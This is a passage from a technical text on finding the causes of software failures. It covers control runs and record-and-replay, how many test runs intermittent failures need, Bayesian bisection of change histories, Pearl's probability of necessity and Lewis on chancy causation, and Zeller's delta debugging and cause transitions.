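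This can happen with `sample`. Suppose a programmer wrongly suspects the code that turns the typed words into numbers, and replaces it with a version that uses extra memory. As a side effect, the cell after the array holds 1961. The program prints 11 14, and she concludes that the old conversion code caused the failure, even though the faulty call on line 35 is still there.

She can guard against this with a control run, in which she makes an edit that should be irrelevant but disturbs the program about as much as the real one. Here she could keep the old conversion code and have it use the same extra memory. Adding a comment would be useless as a control, because the compiler discards comments. The original program fails in every row of this table:

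| With the real edit | With the irrelevant edit | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | The candidate is probably a but-for cause |
| Passes | Passes | The disturbance may explain the success, so the test says nothing about the candidate |
| Fails | Fails | This change to the candidate does not prevent the failure |
| Fails | Passes | The failure is sensitive to timing or memory layout, and the test needs a better control |

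For `sample`, both edited versions would print 11 14, which is the case in the second row. She should then hold the extra cell at 0 and run both versions again. With the cell at 0, the new conversion code prints 0 11 like the old code, and only a change to what the sorting routine does removes the failure. If the original program fails only in some runs, she needs to run each version several times.

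A control run is never perfect, because no irrelevant edit disturbs a program in exactly the same way as the edit that removes the candidate cause. To preserve timing, a programmer could replace a deleted step with a delay of the same length, but the step may have taken a different time in each run. Avoiding the disturbance is often better than matching it. For example, when Zeller halts the program `sample` and changes `size` from 3 to 2 in memory, the code and the position of every variable stay the same.

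Replay makes stronger controls possible. Viennot and colleagues recorded an attack that crashed the mail server Exim and replayed it on a version recompiled with debugging information. This version arranged its memory differently, but DORA reproduced the run without adding or removing any event, and a programmer could examine the program just before it crashed. They also replayed the attack on a patched version to check that the patch stopped it. They presented the recompiled version as an aid to diagnosis, but it also serves as a control, because it is evidence that recompiling alone would not have prevented the crash.

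### Failures that nobody can run again

Recording helps only if someone switched it on before the failure. Several tools slow programs so little that they can stay on in normal use. DORA slowed its test programs by less than 10%, and Reverb increased the loading time of a typical web page by 5.5%. R3 slowed the simplest database requests by up to 25% and complex ones by less than 0.1%. It needs 42 to 100 bytes per request, so one terabyte can hold more than three months of traffic at 1,000 requests per second. But R3 does not reproduce crashes caused by a lack of memory or a broken network connection, because it records nothing about the machine the program runs on.

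When software controls an aircraft or a power station, nobody can repeat the failure at all. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, developed Why-Because Analysis in the 1990s for such accidents. It applies the but-for test by argument, and it takes its account of what would have happened from Lewis. Investigators proceed as follows:

1. They list the events and conditions that they have established.
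2. For each pair that might be connected, they ask whether the second could have happened if the first had not, with everything else as close as possible to what did happen. If it could not, they draw an arrow from the first to the second.
3. For each event, they ask whether it had to happen given all the factors with arrows leading to it. If not, a factor is missing, and they go back to the evidence.

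The third step resembles Mackie's idea of a sufficient group of conditions, and it catches omissions that the but-for test alone would miss. The finished diagram leads from the accident back to the earliest factors the investigators chose to include.

Ladkin's group applied the method to a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw in 1993 and hit an earth bank, killing two people. One of the main wheels had touched down about nine seconds before the other. Until both were down, the software kept off the wing spoilers and reverse thrust, which help slow a plane. They would have come on sooner if the second wheel had touched down with the first, or if the software had required only one wheel on the ground. The second wheel's late touchdown and the software's rule are therefore both but-for causes of the delay, and neither would have been enough without the other.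 The earth bank was a but-for cause of the collision, although it did not affect the braking.

Whether the plane would have stopped in time with earlier braking is a separate question of physics, which depends on its speed, the wind and the water on the runway. Investigators who disagree about the braking distance will also disagree about whether the late braking caused the accident. By Zeller's standard, this reasoning cannot prove a cause, because only an experiment can. But investigators may be able to rerun part of the event. If the flight recorder saved the signals from the wheels, they can feed those signals to the braking software with the rule changed and observe when it would have released the spoilers. They would then have to rely on reasoning only for the plane's path along the runway.

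## Failures that do not occur in every run

If a program always fails under the same conditions, one run without the candidate cause can show whether the failure depended on it. But many programs fail in only some runs, because the order of threads, the clock or the contents of memory differ between runs. If such a program succeeds once a programmer removes the candidate, the candidate may have been a cause, or that run might have succeeded anyway. She has to run the program many more times to find out, and even then she may learn only how probable it is that the candidate caused a particular failure.

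### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the program fails with probability p in each run, and removing the candidate did nothing. The next n runs will all succeed anyway with probability

(1 − p)^n.

A program that fails in 50% of its runs has a 50% chance of passing one run by luck and a 3% chance of passing five in a row. The following table gives the number of clean runs in a row needed to bring the chance of passing by luck below 5% and below 0.5%.

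| Failure rate before the change | Clean runs for less than 5% | Clean runs for less than 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 20% | 14 | 24 |
| 2% | 149 | 263 |
| 1% | 299 | 528 |

For rare failures, the number in the first column of runs is close to 3/p. By this standard, the timing defect that crashed 2% of runs in an earlier example needs 149 clean runs. The programmer had 1,000, which would happen by luck about twice in a billion attempts if the crash rate were still 2%.

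The probability that the candidate did not cause the failure can differ from 5%, because it also depends on how likely the candidate was to be the cause before the test. Suppose she has ten candidates, knows that exactly one is responsible, and considers them equally likely. The program fails in 20% of runs, and she gets 14 clean runs after removing the first candidate. There is still a 28% chance that the first candidate had nothing to do with the failure. After 24 clean runs, the chance is 4%.

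She also has to estimate p. If the program failed in two of its first ten runs, her best estimate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 2.5% to 56%. If p were 2.5%, she would need 119 clean runs instead of 14.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, which they may not be. The sorting program `sample` fails or succeeds depending on what is in the memory cell after its array. If that cell keeps the same content until the computer restarts, 14 clean runs in a row provide little more evidence than one. Alternating between the original program and the changed one helps, because both then run under similar conditions. If the original also succeeds many times in a row, something else has probably changed.

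A single failure after the removal shows that the program can fail without the candidate. The candidate may still have made failures more likely. For example, removing it may have cut the failure rate from 20% to 5%.

### Searching a change history

The same problem comes up at every step when a programmer searches for the change that introduced a failure. Git, a widely used tool for storing versions of a program, has a `bisect` command for this search. The programmer tests the version in the middle of the history. If it fails, the change is in the earlier half, and if it passes, in the later half. Each test halves the number of possible changes, so finding one change among 1,024 takes 10 tests.

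*Time Travel* (2025) explains that this works only if every version before the guilty change tests as good and every version from that change onwards tests as bad. If a bad version passes by luck, the search discards the half that contains the guilty change. All the remaining versions are bad, so if the later tests give the right results, the search identifies the change just after the wrongly passed version as the cause, with no sign that this is wrong.

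If a bad version fails in 20% of runs, it passes all 14 runs at a step 4.4% of the time. If all ten versions she tests are bad, the risk of mistaking at least one for good is 36%. To keep that total under 5%, she needs a risk below 0.5% at each step, which takes 24 runs. She can stop testing a version as soon as it fails once, so a bad version takes an average of about five runs, while a good one takes all 24. If half of the ten versions are good, the whole search takes about 145 runs.

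Rare failures make bisection very slow. *bayesian bisection* (2024) describes a test that had begun to fail about once in 2,700 runs, somewhere in a range of about a thousand changes. Each run took six seconds. Running a version 2,700 times would take four and a half hours, and a bad version would still pass every run 37% of the time. To reduce this risk to 0.5% per step, the programmer would have to run each good version for about a day.

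Automatic systems often run each version too few times. *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU* (Naeem and Henry, 2026) gives figures for syzbot, which tests the Linux kernel and searches its history for the changes that caused the failures it finds. Up to March 2023, syzbot's results included the change that caused the failure in only 364 of 1,070 cases. In 80% of the searches that went wrong, the first error came from a failure that did not reproduce reliably or from a mistake in sorting the failures. Syzbot runs each version up to ten times. If a bad version fails in 20% of runs, all ten runs would pass 11% of the time, and syzbot would wrongly treat the version as good.

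### Keeping a probability for every change

A programmer can avoid throwing away half of the history by giving each change a probability of being the guilty one and revising these probabilities after every run. *bayesian bisection* proposes the following rules, for a test that never fails on a good version:

1. Start with the same probability for every change.
2. If a version passes, multiply the probability of each change up to and including that version by 1 − p. If one of them were guilty, the version would be bad, and a bad version passes with probability 1 − p.
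3. If a version fails, set the probability of every later change to zero.
4. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 100%, and next test the version that divides them most evenly.

Here is how this works for four changes and a failure rate of 20%:

| Results so far | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Version 2 passes once | 22% | 22% | 28% | 28% |
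| Version 2 passes ten times | 5% | 5% | 45% | 45% |
| Version 3 then fails | 9% | 9% | 82% | 0% |

Ordinary bisection would now identify change 3 as the cause. The Bayesian search still gives an 18% chance to the first two changes, so it tests version 2 again. Near the end, it alternates between the last version that seems good and the first known to be bad. The programmer finishes with a long series of passes on one version and some failures on the next, which is convincing evidence even to someone who distrusts the calculation.

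Google has the opposite problem. Its good versions sometimes fail a test, for example because another program has used up the machine's memory. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026) cites a finding that 84% of the changes from passing to failing in Google's tests came from such unreliable, or "flaky", tests and not from changes to the code. *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) therefore presents a Bayesian search, FACF, that includes the possibility that no code change caused the failure.

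FACF assumes that a bad version never passes. One pass therefore rules out that version and all earlier ones as the source of the failure, while a failing run only changes the probabilities. At the start, FACF gives higher probabilities to changes in files closely connected to the test, and it uses past results to estimate how likely the failure is to be a false alarm.

Henderson and colleagues compared FACF with ordinary bisection on 13,600 test failures, about 60% of which were caused by a code change. To check an answer, they reran the test at the version identified as the cause and at the one before it. The answer was wrong if any run passed at the first version or none passed at the second. They made at least eight runs for each check and repeated the checks 17 hours later.

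When a change had caused the failure, FACF found it in about 97.5% of cases, a small gain over the 96.1% for bisection with one run per step. FACF's advantage was much larger when no change had caused the failure, because ordinary bisection cannot give that answer unless someone adds reruns. Overall, FACF was more accurate than every version of bisection tested, and only bisection without reruns needed fewer runs. The comparison may favor FACF, because the test cases came from answers that FACF had given in normal use at Google.

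Good starting probabilities can also shorten a search when the test is reliable. *BISCEPTER* (2026) bases them on records of where the changes that caused past failures have usually been. In an example from the compiler GCC, it found the change that caused the failure among 172,573 changes in 10 tests, compared with 18 for halving. The example favors the method because the change was among the most recent 0.1%. With an unreliable test, the reduction in test runs could be larger, because skipping a step would also avoid its reruns.

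### When good and bad versions both fail

Sometimes a program has always failed now and then, and has recently begun to fail more often. No single run then proves anything about a version. *Git Bayesect* (2026) presents a tool for this case that doesn't need to know either failure rate in advance. For each change that might be guilty, it divides all the runs so far into those before and those after the change. It then calculates how probable the results would be if each group had a single failure rate, averaged over all possible rates. If every rate is equally likely at the start, a group with y failures and m passes contributes

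y! m! / (y + m + 1)!

to this probability. (The exclamation mark means the product of all whole numbers up to that one.)

Suppose the oldest version fails in 1 of 20 runs, the middle version in 2 of 20 and the newest in 9 of 20. If the change that raised the failure rate came after the middle version, the old rate accounts for 3 failures in 40 runs and the new rate for 9 in 20. If it came before, the old rate accounts for 1 in 20 and the new rate for 11 in 40. The formula gives these results 28 times the probability if the change came after the middle version than if it came before. The tool assumes that the failure rate changed only once and that runs on each side of the change are independent, so it can mislead if two changes each made the program fail slightly more often.

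Naeem and Henry compared Git Bayesect with the simpler method of repeating each test up to a fixed limit. They used the histories of two programs that run software in isolated containers, and searched for the change that fixed a timing bug rather than the one that introduced it. They also tested their own tool, Chronos, which makes the program wait at the critical point until the competing step has finished, so that a bad version fails every time. Each result for Git Bayesect and for repeated testing comes from five searches.

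| Failure rate of bad versions | Changes | Fixed limit: correct, median runs | Git Bayesect: correct, median runs | Chronos: runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21.5% | 19 | 5 of 5, 36 | 5 of 5, 165 | 6 |
| 21.5% | 1,267 | 5 of 5, 68 | 4 of 5, 235 | 12 |
| 4.0% | 32 | 5 of 5, 475 | 5 of 5, 398 | 7 |
| 0.10% | 67 | 1 of 5, 27,350 | 0 of 5, 40,000 | 16 |

Git Bayesect may have needed more runs than the fixed limit at the highest failure rate because it allows for failures in good versions, and there were none here. But the fixed limit has to suit the failure rate. In a separate set of searches through 19 changes, with a failure rate of about 19%, searches that ran each version once never found the right change in ten attempts, while those with a limit of 50 runs found it every time.

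Better calculation cannot eliminate most of the extra runs that intermittent failures require. Naeem and Henry prove that when bad versions fail 20.4% of the time and good ones never do, one run provides at most 0.116 bits of information about where the change is. A reliable test can provide a whole bit, enough to halve the number of suspect changes. Any method that is right 95% of the time therefore needs more than 32 runs on average to search 19 changes. At a failure rate of 1%, even a Bayesian search that knew the rate needed about 790 runs in their simulations.

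Making the failure happen more often reduces the number of runs needed. Chronos found the right change in all 27 reported searches, running each version it tested once. But someone has to specify which steps compete, so it is more useful for finding when a defect the programmer already understands was introduced than for finding an unknown one.

### Raising the failure rate and causing this failure

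Suppose a program fails in 30% of runs with its cache (a store of recent results) on and in 10% of runs with the cache off. The programmer switched the cache on or off at random before each run, so no confounder explains the difference, and she can conclude that the cache raises the failure rate. With about 62 runs of each kind, she would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large at the usual 5% significance level.

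She may also want to know whether the cache caused one particular failure, such as the one that lost a customer's order last night. The failure rates do not settle this, because some runs with the cache on would have failed with it off too. Judea Pearl defined the "probability of necessity" for such questions. It is the probability that the effect would not have occurred without the candidate, given that both occurred, and so that the candidate was a but-for cause.

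Imagine 100 runs, each of which has a definite outcome with the cache on and another with it off. The programmer can observe only one outcome of each run. All three rows of this table give failure rates of 30% and 10%:

| Effect of the cache | Runs that fail either way | Runs that fail only with it | Runs that fail only without it | Failures with the cache that needed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It never prevents a failure | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
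| The two outcomes are unrelated | 3 | 27 | 7 | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| It prevents every failure that would occur without it | 0 | 30 | 10 | 30 of 30 (100%) |

The share cannot be lower than two thirds. Only 10 of the 100 runs fail without the cache, so at most 10 of the 30 failures would have happened anyway. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, prove the general result. If no confounder affects the comparison, then

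PN ≥ 1 − P(E | not C) / P(E | C),

where PN is the probability of necessity, C is the candidate and E is the failure. For the cache this gives 1 − 0.10/0.30 = 2/3. If the candidate never prevents a failure, PN is exactly 2/3.

That second condition is often doubtful for timing defects. A cache changes how fast the threads run, so it could make them collide in some runs and keep them apart in others. The programmer should then say there is at least a two-thirds probability that the cache caused last night's failure.

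Tian and Pearl report that courts have often held a defendant responsible only if exposure to a substance such as a chemical more than doubled the risk of the harm. If the risk more than doubles, PN is above one half, which meets the legal standard of "more probable than not". The rule is cautious because PN can exceed one half even when the risk rises by less. If a program fails in 15% of runs with a cache and 10% without it, the formula shows only that PN is at least one third, but it could be much higher.

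*Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends the method to outcomes that come in degrees. The extended method could apply to a program that may finish normally, finish late or crash.

### When an experiment gives the wrong probability

The bound of two thirds applies to failures in runs like those in the experiment, and last night's run may have been different. Tian and Pearl illustrate the danger with invented figures for a drug. In an experiment that assigns the drug at random, 16 of every 1,000 people who take it die, and 14 of every 1,000 who don't. Someone who put these rates into the formula would get 12.5% and conclude that the drug probably did not kill a particular patient.

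But that patient chose to take the drug. Among people who make their own choice, half take it, and 2 of every 1,000 takers die, compared with 28 of every 1,000 who avoid it. Consider 2,000 such people, 1,000 who take the drug and 1,000 who avoid it. According to the experiment, 28 of the 2,000 would die if none of them took it. All 28 of those deaths occur among the 1,000 who avoid it, so both takers who died would have lived without the drug, and PN is 100%.

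In this example, terminally ill patients avoid the drug. A program's optional fast mode could produce the same figures if only people with reliable computers switched it on. In random tests, the mode would seem to hardly matter, although it caused every failure among the people who used it. The programmer needs both her experiment and the records from real use to discover this.

### Causes that only change the chance

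The probability of necessity assumes that there is a fact about what would have happened without the candidate, even if nobody knows it. Lewis (1986), in *Postscripts to "Causation"*, thinks there may be no such fact when events depend on real chance. He imagines someone who connects a bomb to a device that will detonate the bomb if it counts enough radioactive decays. If the bomb explodes, that person caused the explosion, however unlikely it was. The plain but-for test gives the same answer, because without the connection the bomb would have had no chance of exploding.

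The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a dial that controls how many decays the bomb needs. Someone turns the dial from a setting that makes an explosion very unlikely to one that makes it likely, and the bomb explodes. We can't say that the bomb wouldn't have exploded if the dial had been left alone, because there was a small chance that it would. Lewis therefore revises his definition so that an event *e* depends causally on *c* if, without *c*, the chance of *e* would have been much lower than it actually was just after *c* occurred.

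He uses "much lower" to mean lower by a large factor, not by many percentage points, so a drop from 1% to 0.1% counts as much as a drop from 100% to 10%. He sets no minimum factor, so it is unclear whether the cache, which triples the failure rate, would qualify. His definition, like the plain but-for test, excludes a warning line that merely accompanies crashes.

Lewis discusses an opponent who would rather speak of a probable cause. Suppose the effect had an 88% chance of happening with the candidate and would have had a 3% chance without it. The opponent says the candidate was probably a but-for cause, and that there is a 3% chance that the effect would have happened anyway. Lewis replies that if the chance is real, nothing in the world makes it true that the effect would have happened anyway, or that it would not have. The laws of nature and everything that had happened up to then determine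 only the chance.

But Lewis accepts the opponent's view for what he calls "counterfeit chance", where the outcome depends on details too small for anyone to discover in advance. Most unreliable programs fit this description, because earlier events in the computer determine the thread order and the leftover contents of memory. So it makes sense to say there is a probability of at least two thirds that the cache caused last night's failure. Lewis's revised definition is needed when the outcome depends on real chance, for example when a particle from a radioactive decay changes a value in memory.

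### Causation without determinism

Zeller holds that nobody can prove causality without determinism. Lewis, however, distinguishes causation from determinism. He calls "causality" a "naughty word" because it can mean either one, and he thinks the effects of most actual causes are probably a matter of chance.

Zeller's claim is about proof, though, and it is partly right. When a program fails only sometimes, one failing run with the candidate and one successful run without it prove nothing. But by running the program often enough, a programmer can establish beyond reasonable doubt that the candidate raises the failure rate. In some cases she can come close to certainty about a single failure. Suppose the program fails in 200 of 1,000 runs with the candidate and in none of 1,000 runs without it. She can be 95% confident that the failure rate without the candidate is below 0.3%. If the true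 rate with the candidate is 20%, PN is at least 1 − 0.003/0.20 = 98.5%.

More runs do not help in the same way when the program also fails without the candidate. Even if a million runs established very precisely that the program fails 30% of the time with the cache on and 10% with it off, the probability that the cache caused last night's failure could still be anything from two thirds to one. To narrow that range, the programmer needs to know more about last night's run. If she has a recording, she can repeat the run with the same thread order and the cache off. This is the deterministic experiment that Zeller asks for, provided that the recorded thread order is still possible with the cache off.

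## Narrowing many differences down to a few

A but-for test checks one candidate cause at a time, but a failing case and a passing case may differ in thousands of ways. Zeller (1999) faced this problem when a new release of the debugger GDB, which had 178,000 changed lines since the previous release, stopped working for him. He proposed searching such differences automatically and called the method delta debugging, after the Greek letter mathematicians often use for a difference. It needs only a list of differences and a script that checks whether the failure occurs. The differences can be code edits, pieces of the input or values in memory.

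### Split, test and split again

Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, give a version of the algorithm that shrinks a failing input. Here "fails" means that the original failure occurs:

1. Split the input into two parts of about equal size.
2. Test each part alone. If one fails, keep only that part and go back to step 1.
3. If no part fails, test each complement, which is everything except one part. If a complement fails, discard the missing part and go back to step 2 with the parts that remain.
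4. If no complement fails either, split the input into twice as many parts and go back to step 2.
5. Stop when every part is a single element and no complement fails.

Keeping only one small part of the input removes a lot at once, but a small part often lacks something required to trigger the failure. Keeping its complement, the rest of the input, removes less but is more likely to make the program fail because the complement is closer to the original input.

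Suppose an input has eight lines, and the program crashes if the input contains lines 1, 7 and 8. With only one or two of these lines, the program stops with a different error. With none of them, it finishes normally. The search goes as follows:

| Lines left | Parts | Part that fails | Complement that fails | New tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 | 1–4, 5–8 | None | None | 2 |
| 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | None | All but 3–4 | 6 |
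| 1 2 5 6 7 8 | 1–2, 5–6, 7–8 | None | All but 5–6 | 1 |
| 1 2 7 8 | 1–2, 7–8 | None | None | 0 |
| 1 2 7 8 | 1, 2, 7, 8 | None | All but 2 | 6 |
| 1 7 8 | 1, 7, 8 | None | None | 2 |

This takes 17 different tests. The same sets of lines come up repeatedly, so the script should store each result instead of running the test again. (Zeller and Hildebrandt count 19 tests for this example because they include two of the repeats.)

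For an input of n elements, the search needs at most 2 log₂ n tests if a single element is responsible and every part that contains it fails. The worst case is n² + 3n tests. If no test gives a useful result until every part is a single element, the search takes 4n tests to get that far. If only the last complement fails in each round after that, it takes another n² − n. For 1,000 lines, the best case is about 20 tests and the worst is about a million.

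Unresolved outcomes, in which the program neither works nor fails in the original way, push the search towards the worst case. They are very common when the elements depend on one another. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* (Cleve and Zeller, 2000) describes this problem in the search through GDB. Cleve and Zeller divided the new release into 8,721 edits, but hardly any selection of these produced a consistent program. The search still found the one edit responsible, after 470 tests averaging 190 seconds each, or about a day. Keeping edits to the same files and directories together reduced this to 289 tests, and also grouping edits by function reduced it to 97 tests, which took about four hours.

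### A result that could still be smaller

The algorithm guarantees a 1-minimal result, which means that removing any single element makes the failure disappear, but removing two elements at once might not.

Suppose a program fails on exactly two inputs, {a, b, c, d} and {a, c}. For example, b and d could be an opening and a closing bracket around c, so that removing only one of them makes the input invalid. Starting from {a, b, c, d}, the search proceeds as follows:

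1. It tests {a, b} and {c, d}. Neither fails.
2. It tests a, b, c and d separately. None fails.
3. It tests {b, c, d}, {a, c, d}, {a, b, d} and {a, b, c}. None fails.
4. It stops and returns all four elements.

It never tests {a, c}, because it never removes b and d together. If the first split had happened to put a and c in the same half, it would have found the smaller input immediately. To be sure nothing smaller fails, we would have to test every selection of elements. Not counting the full input and the empty one, that takes 14 tests for four elements and about 150 billion trillion for 77.

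The brackets pass the but-for test, since the program would not have failed if b alone had been missing. But they are causes only in the sense that removing one breaks something else. A programmer therefore can't assume that every element of a 1-minimal input is related to the defect.

The reduced input can also make the program fail for a different reason than the original did. Zeller and Hildebrandt give the example of a program that fails whenever an HTML tag is opened but not closed. In the input `<A></A><B>`, the unclosed tag is `<B>`. If the search splits this input into `<A>` and `</A><B>`, the program fails on the first part alone, so the search returns `<A>`, even though that tag was closed in the original input and did not cause the failure.

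### Shrinking inputs for GCC and Mozilla

Zeller and Hildebrandt tried the algorithm on a 755-character program that crashed the compiler GCC. It contained the same function as `fail.c`, the ten-line program discussed earlier. They treated every character as a separate element and gave the algorithm no information about the C language. Two tests reduced the program to 188 characters. Another 731 tests, which took 34 seconds, reduced it to 77, removing even the unnecessary spaces and shortening the function's name from `mult` to `t`. Most of the later tests were useless because they gave GCC an invalid program.

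They also searched GCC's settings for options that prevented the crash. GCC crashed only when it was optimizing the code, and turning on all 31 options that influence optimization prevented the crash. In seven tests, they found one option that prevented it by itself, and in seven more they found a second. GCC still crashed with only the other 29 options on.

Their other main example was a crash in the web browser Mozilla. A user had reported that it crashed when he printed a certain page twice with particular margins. The researchers recorded 95 mouse and keyboard actions that led to the crash, and the algorithm reduced them to three in 82 tests: pressing Alt+P, pressing the mouse button on "Print" and releasing it. The margins and the second printing did not matter. In another 57 tests, the algorithm reduced the page from 896 lines to one. These 139 tests took 35 minutes. In 26 more tests,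 it removed single characters from the remaining line until only `<SELECT>`, the tag for a list of choices, was left. The bug report could then say in one sentence that printing `<SELECT>` causes a crash.

The original page had several `<SELECT>` tags, and the algorithm returned only one. That tag is a but-for cause of the crash in the reduced page, but probably not in the original, because the other tags would have crashed Mozilla without it.

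The result also depends on how the script recognizes the failure. Zeller and Hildebrandt fed random characters to six Unix programs, including nroff, which formats documents. When the script accepted any crash, one input of 1,000 characters shrank to 2, but those 2 characters caused a different crash from the original. When the script also required the same function calls to be in progress when the program crashed, the input shrank only to 60 characters.

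Guaranteeing 1-minimality can take far more work than most of the shrinking. For flex, a tool that generates text-scanning programs, 494 tests were enough to cut a million random characters to 2,122. It took over 10,000 more tests to remove one more character and check that no other single character could be removed. A programmer who only wants a manageable example can stop much earlier.

### Isolating a difference instead

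The second version of delta debugging looks for a small difference between a failing input and a passing one. The failing input always contains everything in the passing one, which may be empty at the start. The algorithm tests inputs that lie between the two. If such an input fails, it becomes the new failing input, and if it passes, it becomes the new passing input. Either way, the difference shrinks. The search stops when, for every element found only in the failing input, adding it to the passing input would stop that input from passing, and removing it from the failing input would stop that input from failing.

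Passing tests now help too, so the search needs at most log₂ n tests if every test either passes or fails. In that case it always ends with a single element. Zeller and Hildebrandt compared both versions on the same inputs:

| Input | Shrinking: tests | What is left | Isolating: tests | Difference found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line of HTML for Mozilla | 26 | `<SELECT>` | 7 | `<` |
| Program for GCC (755 characters) | 733 | 77 characters | 59 | 2 characters |
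| Random input for flex (10,000 characters) | 37,029 | 6,749 characters | 23 | 1 character |

A small difference can be hard to interpret. The `<` matters only because the word `SELECT` comes after it, and the one character isolated for flex matters only because 7,804 others are already there. The shrunken input contains everything needed for the failure, but to understand an isolated difference, the programmer also needs to look at what the two inputs have in common.

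There may also be several minimal differences. For GCC, the search described above changed `i = i + j + 1` to `i = j + 1`, so the difference was `i +`. In *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs*, Zeller (2002) searched the shorter `fail.c`, which contains the same line, but divided the program at punctuation marks such as brackets and semicolons instead of treating it as a row of characters. After 21 tests, he found a different difference, `+ 1.0`, on another line. Removing either `i +` or `+ 1.0` stops the crash, and which one the programmer sees depends on how the algorithm splits the input.

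Intermittent failures also affect the two versions differently. When we shrink an input, a test that passes by chance makes the algorithm keep something it could have removed, so the result is larger than necessary but still fails. When we isolate a difference, such a pass can lead the search to the wrong element, so the programmer has to repeat passing tests, as in bisection.

### Reducers that use the structure of the input

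Both versions treat the input as a list of elements, but many inputs are more like trees. A web page may contain a table, which contains rows, which contain cells. Hierarchical delta debugging searches the top level of the tree first, then moves down one level at a time. It can discard an entire table in one test, and all the inputs it tries are well formed, so fewer outcomes are unresolved.

Some reducers can also replace part of the tree with something smaller from inside it. This solves the problem with {a, b, c, d}, because the reducer can replace the brackets and their content with the content alone. Zeller and Hildebrandt had already suggested replacing pieces of input with smaller ones instead of cutting them out.

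By 2025, researchers had also changed how the search chooses its parts. One approach splits the input by size instead of by the number of elements. Suppose a file has one function of 900 lines and nine functions of 10 lines each. Splitting it into two groups of five functions gives parts of 940 and 50 lines. Splitting it by size puts the long function in its own part, so if that function is irrelevant to the failure, the search can remove it by itself in one test.

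A reducer can also estimate how likely each element is to be necessary for the failure. If removing a group of elements makes the failure disappear, the reducer raises its estimate for each of them and next tries to remove elements with lower estimates. This resembles the Bayesian searches through a program's history.

Some reducers use a language model to generate changes that deleting code alone cannot make, such as replacing a call to a short function with the function's body. The reducer tests each change and keeps it only if the failure remains, so a bad change uses up a test run but does not affect the result.

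Researchers have also used many failing tests together instead of shrinking one. They infer an automaton from sequences of actions that do and don't trigger a failure. The automaton is a diagram of the orders in which the actions lead to the failure. Unlike a single reduced input, it can show that several minimal inputs are variations on one pattern.

### Searching the program's memory

Finding `+ 1.0` doesn't tell a programmer what to repair in GCC, which handles arithmetic in many places. Zeller therefore applied the same search to the program's state. A tool stops a failing run and a passing run at the same line and lists the variables whose values differ. It copies some of the failing run's values into the passing run and lets that run continue. If it then fails, those values are enough to cause the failure, and the tool tries fewer of them.

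In the sorting program `sample`, the runs with inputs 11 14 and 9 8 7 differ in 12 values at the start of the sorting routine. The first test copied six of these values and did not produce the failure (a printed zero, as before), which left the other six. Further tests narrowed these to `a[2]`, the cell that holds the stray 0.

The search finds other variables at other moments in the same run, and Cleve and Zeller used this to search through time as well. They first compared the two runs at the beginning, where changing only `argc` determined whether the failure occurred. Then they compared the runs just before the output, where the cause was `a[0]`. `argc` still had its old value at that point, but changing it no longer affected whether the program failed. The cause must have moved from one variable to another in between, so they examined a point near the middle and repeated the search on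 each side.

They call a moment when one variable stops being a cause of the failure and another starts a cause transition. `sample` has three:

| Lines | The cause moves from | To | What happens there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32–35 | `argc` | `a[2]` | The program fills the array and calls the sorting routine with `argc` |
| 17 | `a[2]` | `v` | The routine copies the cell into the variable `v` |
| 21 | `v` | `a[0]` | The routine writes `v` to the front of the array |

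The faulty call is on line 35, while lines 17 and 21 are correct code that passes the 0 along. The search can't place the first transition more exactly because the passing run has one more number to store than the failing one, so the runs have no matching point between the middle of the loop on lines 32 and 33 and the call on line 35.

For the GCC crash, the method produced a chain of nine transitions. The cause was first the name of the input file, then the characters `+ 1.0`, then an extra node for the addition in GCC's tree, and finally the circular link that crashed GCC. The last transition was at the line `return x;`. The faulty function call was one step earlier, where `x` got its value. It did not appear in the chain because only the failing run executed it, so there was nothing to compare it with.

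By Cleve and Zeller's count, a programmer who started from the last transition would have had to read two of GCC's 338,000 lines. That count assumes she would have chosen to start there. The search took about 12 hours, mostly because the debugger was slow to read and change GCC's memory.

### How close the transitions come to the defect

Cleve and Zeller evaluated the method on the Siemens suite, a set of seven C programs of 170 to 560 lines, with 132 faulty versions that each contain one planted defect. They could use 129 of these versions. They assumed that a programmer begins at the reported lines and follows the program's dependencies outward, one step at a time, until she reaches the defect. They measured how much of the program she would have to read.

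The comparison was with the best earlier method on this suite, by Renieris and Reiss, which picks the passing run most similar to the failing one and reports the lines that only one of them executes. The table shows the share of test runs in which the programmer would find the defect within a given part of the program:

| Method | Exact line | First 10% | First 20% | First 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
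| Most similar run | 0% | 17% | 26% | 38% |
| Cause transitions | 5% | 26% | 38% | 51% |
| Cause transitions, skipping code that cannot be connected to them | 5% | 36% | 42% | 48% |
| Cause transitions, if the programmer can recognize infected values | 5% | 31% | 42% | 55% |

This is a clear improvement, but the method finds the exact line only about one time in twenty. In 45% of the runs, none of the methods let the programmer skip more than 60% of the program. Some defects have no predictable location. For example, if someone forgot to initialize a variable, the missing line could go almost anywhere before the variable's first use.

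Besides Tarantula, two other statistical methods, one by Liblit and colleagues, did better than cause transitions on these programs. According to Zeller's chart in *Locating Failure Causes*, they led to the defect within the first 10% of the code in 42% and 57% of cases, compared with 35% for cause transitions. The chart also lists 5,542 runs for the statistical methods and 2 for cause transitions, which need only one failing and one passing run. For the evaluation, however, Cleve and Zeller chose the passing run that gave the most transitions.

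They are therefore most useful to a programmer who has too few recorded tests for statistics.

### States that no real run reaches

Copying values from one run into another creates a mixed state that may never occur in a normal run. Zeller discusses the simple case of a copied pointer. A pointer holds the address of something in memory, and an address from the failing run may not point to anything useful in the passing run. Copying one such pointer into GCC would crash it immediately, and that crash would not help explain the original failure.

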